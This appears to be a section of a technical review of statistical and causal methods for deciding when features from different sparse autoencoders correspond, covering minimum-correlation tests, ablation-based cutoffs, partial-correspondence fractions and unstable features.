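A researcher who wants to show that two units are close can test the null that their true correlation is at most 0.5. Shuffling can't do this, because it creates data in which the correlation is about zero. Fisher's transformation can, if the researcher measures the distance from 0.5 instead of from zero:

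$$z=\sqrt{n-3}\,\bigl(\operatorname{artanh}(r)-\operatorname{artanh}(0.5)\bigr)$$

For example, suppose a pair chosen in advance has a correlation of 0.52 over 10,000 independent samples. Its $z$ is about 58 when tested against zero, but about 2.7 when tested against 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. That p-value would be convincing for a single pair, but it is above the threshold of 0.00064 that BH applies when it accepts 1,253 of 98,304 neurons at an FDR of 5 percent.

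The table shows the correlation that a pair needs to meet that threshold.

| Independent samples | To reject "the correlation is zero" | To reject "the correlation is at most 0.5" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.524 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.502 |

With more text, the requirement in the middle column falls towards zero, so almost any real relationship eventually passes. The requirement in the right-hand column falls towards 0.5, so more text makes that test more precise without making it accept looser matches.

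The formula assumes that the researcher chose the pair before looking at the data, but a best match is chosen from the data. Suppose a unit has 100 candidate matches, each with a true correlation of 0.5 with it, and the errors in the measured correlations are independent. Each candidate has only a 0.3 percent chance of a measured correlation of at least 0.52, but the chance that at least one candidate reaches that level is 29 percent.

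The remedy is to choose each unit's best match on one half of the documents and test that pair on the other half. Any luck that raised the pair's correlation on the first half does not carry over to the second. With 10,000 samples in total, testing on half of them raises the required correlation only slightly, from 0.524 to 0.533.

For features that rarely fire, where Fisher's formula is unreliable, resampling whole documents would give a more realistic margin of error.

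In a study as large as that of GPT-2 medium, a minimum-correlation test with a threshold of 0.5 would produce almost the same list as a plain correlation cutoff of 0.5. Even if each context window counted as only one observation, an observed correlation of 0.51 would pass the test. The test accounts for noise, but the researcher still has to justify choosing 0.5 as the threshold.

### Same direction, different activity

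A minimum correlation also applies to only one kind of similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues used two simple constructions to prove that similarity in direction and similarity in activity can disagree completely.

In the first, the model's activation vector always points along one direction $g$, with a varying strength $z$. An SAE represents it with two features that both have direction $g$. One fires when $z$ is at most 2, and the other when $z$ is above 2.

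In the second, the vector is $z(g_1+g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles. One feature has direction $g_1$ and the other $g_2$, and both always fire with strength $z$.

These examples create ties in matching. If two SAEs had both learned the first pair of features, each feature would have a perfect counterpart in the other SAE. But a search by direction would find two candidates with a cosine of 1 and might pick the one that never fires at the same time as the feature being matched.

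Two features can also differ in what they do to the model's output. For features whose removal has a small enough effect to treat the rest of the model as linear, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

$$\text{similarity of effects}=\text{activation similarity}\times\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

Here $d_j$ and $d_k$ are the features' directions, and $J$ is the matrix that turns a change at this layer into a change in the output. The component that two directions share can have no effect on the output. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, removing one feature pushes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other.

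### Fitting a cutoff to an outcome

Comparing those effects directly gives a researcher a reason to prefer one cutoff to another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) makes this comparison for two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a list of vectors. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched them one to one by decoder direction with features in each of the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

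For each pair, Li removed (ablated) the first feature from the encoder's activations and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Li then restored the feature, removed its match from the second SAE instead, and recorded that change, $\delta'$. The error, summed over 500 images that had not been used for training, is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

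A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the right direction but only half as strongly would barely pass.

Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. When Li reassigned the matches at random among the sampled features, none of the 4,608 resulting pairs passed, while 640 of the 1,536 correct pairs for the same features did. Li added this control after seeing the main results, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

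The table compares two rules for accepting pairs without running the ablation test. The first accepts a pair if its encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7. The second requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. Li chose these values because they best predicted the test's results in a fourth setting, then kept them fixed for the other three.

| Setting | Pairs that pass the test | Accepted at 0.7 | Of these, fail the test | Accepted at 0.96 and 0.71 | Of these, fail the test |
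|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 41% | 255 | 1.6% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 21% | 993 | 0.1% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 11% | 1,734 | 0.9% |

No pair with a cosine of 0.7 or lower passed in these settings, so the usual cutoff excluded only pairs that failed. But it also accepted many pairs whose members have different effects. The fitted cutoffs rejected nearly all of those, though they also rejected 4 to 17 percent of the pairs that passed.

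This is a much better way to justify a cutoff than picking a round number. But it moves the arbitrary choice from the cutoff to the tolerance, which Li set at 0.25. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 7.5 percent of pairs would pass with a tolerance of 0.1, and 16.3 percent would pass with a tolerance of 0.5.

A formula in the same paper shows how closely a tolerance and a cutoff are related. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activations and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, the error at the layer where the features are removed is

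$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

This error is lowest when $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-(c\rho)^2$. A tolerance of 0.25 at that layer therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. A decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of at least 0.51, even if the two features fire in perfect proportion, so using 0.7 as a cutoff means accepting an error of about a half.

Li also used this formula to predict which pairs would pass, again with a limit of 0.25. The formula was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the two cosines. It doesn't require running the later layers, but it can miss differences that arise in them. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, on images that Li had not used to find that pair.

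Li's experiment confirms that a shared decoder direction alone is not enough to show that two features are the same. Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but exchanged the parts that determine when each feature fires. All 640 pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed.

Li did not test language models, so the cutoffs of 0.96 and 0.71 may not suit them. Passing a cutoff also doesn't show that two features have the same meaning. Li tried to check for shared meaning by naming features after the objects they respond to, but more than 90% of the features had no clear name.

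### When the label is right and the effect is not

Researchers often describe a matched feature by the token or concept it responds to, but this description needs a separate test. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation supported the link between feature and token for 45 percent of features overall, and for 24 to 58 percent in each of the four SAEs.

Some features may have failed because the test was not sensitive enough. The researchers checked this by running it on directions they had constructed to affect a particular token. In the two SAEs for Pythia-160M, where the test had supported 40 percent of the features, it detected 90 percent of the constructed directions. Poor sensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures there, unless the features' real effects are much weaker than those of the constructed directions. In the two SAEs for the larger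 Pythia-410M, the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so a failure there provides little information.

The result also depends on the intervention. When the researchers activated features where they are normally inactive, instead of removing them where they are active, 65 percent of them had the expected effect. About 70 percent passed at least one of the two tests.

Two features with the same label can also differ in how much the model depends on them. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared 474 pairs of features from two families of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, where both features in a pair respond to the same token. For tokens from code and mathematics, the number of layers in which each feature is causally necessary differed by at most two in 93 percent of pairs. For function words such as "the", this was true of only 29 percent. The paper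 suggests that several features together represent such common words, and that each type of SAE divides the representation among features differently.

### Measuring partial correspondence

When features divide their work differently, a yes-or-no label loses information. Suvorikova and colleagues instead estimate how much of one feature corresponds to each feature in another SAE. They give every feature a weight $a_j$, its share of its SAE's total energy, and distribute that weight over the other SAE's features so that similar features receive most of it. (A smoothing term spreads the weight a little more evenly.) If $P_{jk}$ is the weight that goes from feature $j$ to feature $k$, the fraction of $j$ that corresponds to $k$ is

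$$T_{jk}=\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j}$$

Suppose one SAE has a single feature where another has two, which fire on separate inputs and carry 70 and 30 percent of the single feature's energy. Their activation similarities to it are the square roots of those fractions, 0.84 and 0.55, so only the first would count as a match at a cutoff of 0.7.

The fractions also show when a correspondence is one-sided. In two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, Suvorikova and colleagues found a pair of features that respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99 percent of the first feature's weight went to the second, but that weight made up only 55 percent of the second feature's total.

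To measure the uncertainty, they resample whole documents and repeat the entire calculation. This gives confidence bands that should contain the true values of all the chosen fractions at once in 95 percent of studies. As with the minimum-correlation test, the researcher has to choose the fractions in advance or on separate data. In simulations where the true values were known, the bands contained them 94.5 to 95.5 percent of the time. The bands contained them much less often when a few rare documents had a large influence, which is also when chance matches are most likely.

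The bands show how much the fractions would vary with other documents of the same kind, but not with other kinds of text or newly trained SAEs. The fractions clearly depend on the kind of text, since 91 of 120 differed significantly between stories about families and stories about animals, even after a Bonferroni correction. New seeds may matter more than new documents. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared the average mismatch between SAEs on the two kinds of story, the standard error from seeds was about twice the standard error from documents.

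### Features without a counterpart

A feature that fails to match may still belong to a subspace that recurs across models. For example, one SAE might describe a four-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Another might use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so nothing matches at a cutoff of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

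Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They took the unstable features, which reappear in at most 5 percent of other SAEs, and computed the main directions along which those features vary. The main directions from one seed approximated the unstable features from other seeds well. The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, roughly 60 percent of the space compared with 80 percent. But a random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions would capture about 60 percent of any direction's squared length, so the evidence is stronger for the first few main directions than for the whole region the unstable features occupy.

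Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs with different seeds recovered them almost every time. The other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found similar planes, but each of these features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable, though they note that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

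The unstable features also seem to matter less. Removing them damaged the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features because those fire less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of stable features did.

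Two SAEs can share a subspace even when the second can't reproduce what an unmatched feature in the first does. Li tried to replace each feature with the best weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. Of the 544 to 2,048 pairs per setting with a cosine of 0.7 or lower, this worked for at most 11. The other SAE's directions may combine to match the feature's direction, but its features fire on different inputs, so no fixed set of weights works for all inputs.
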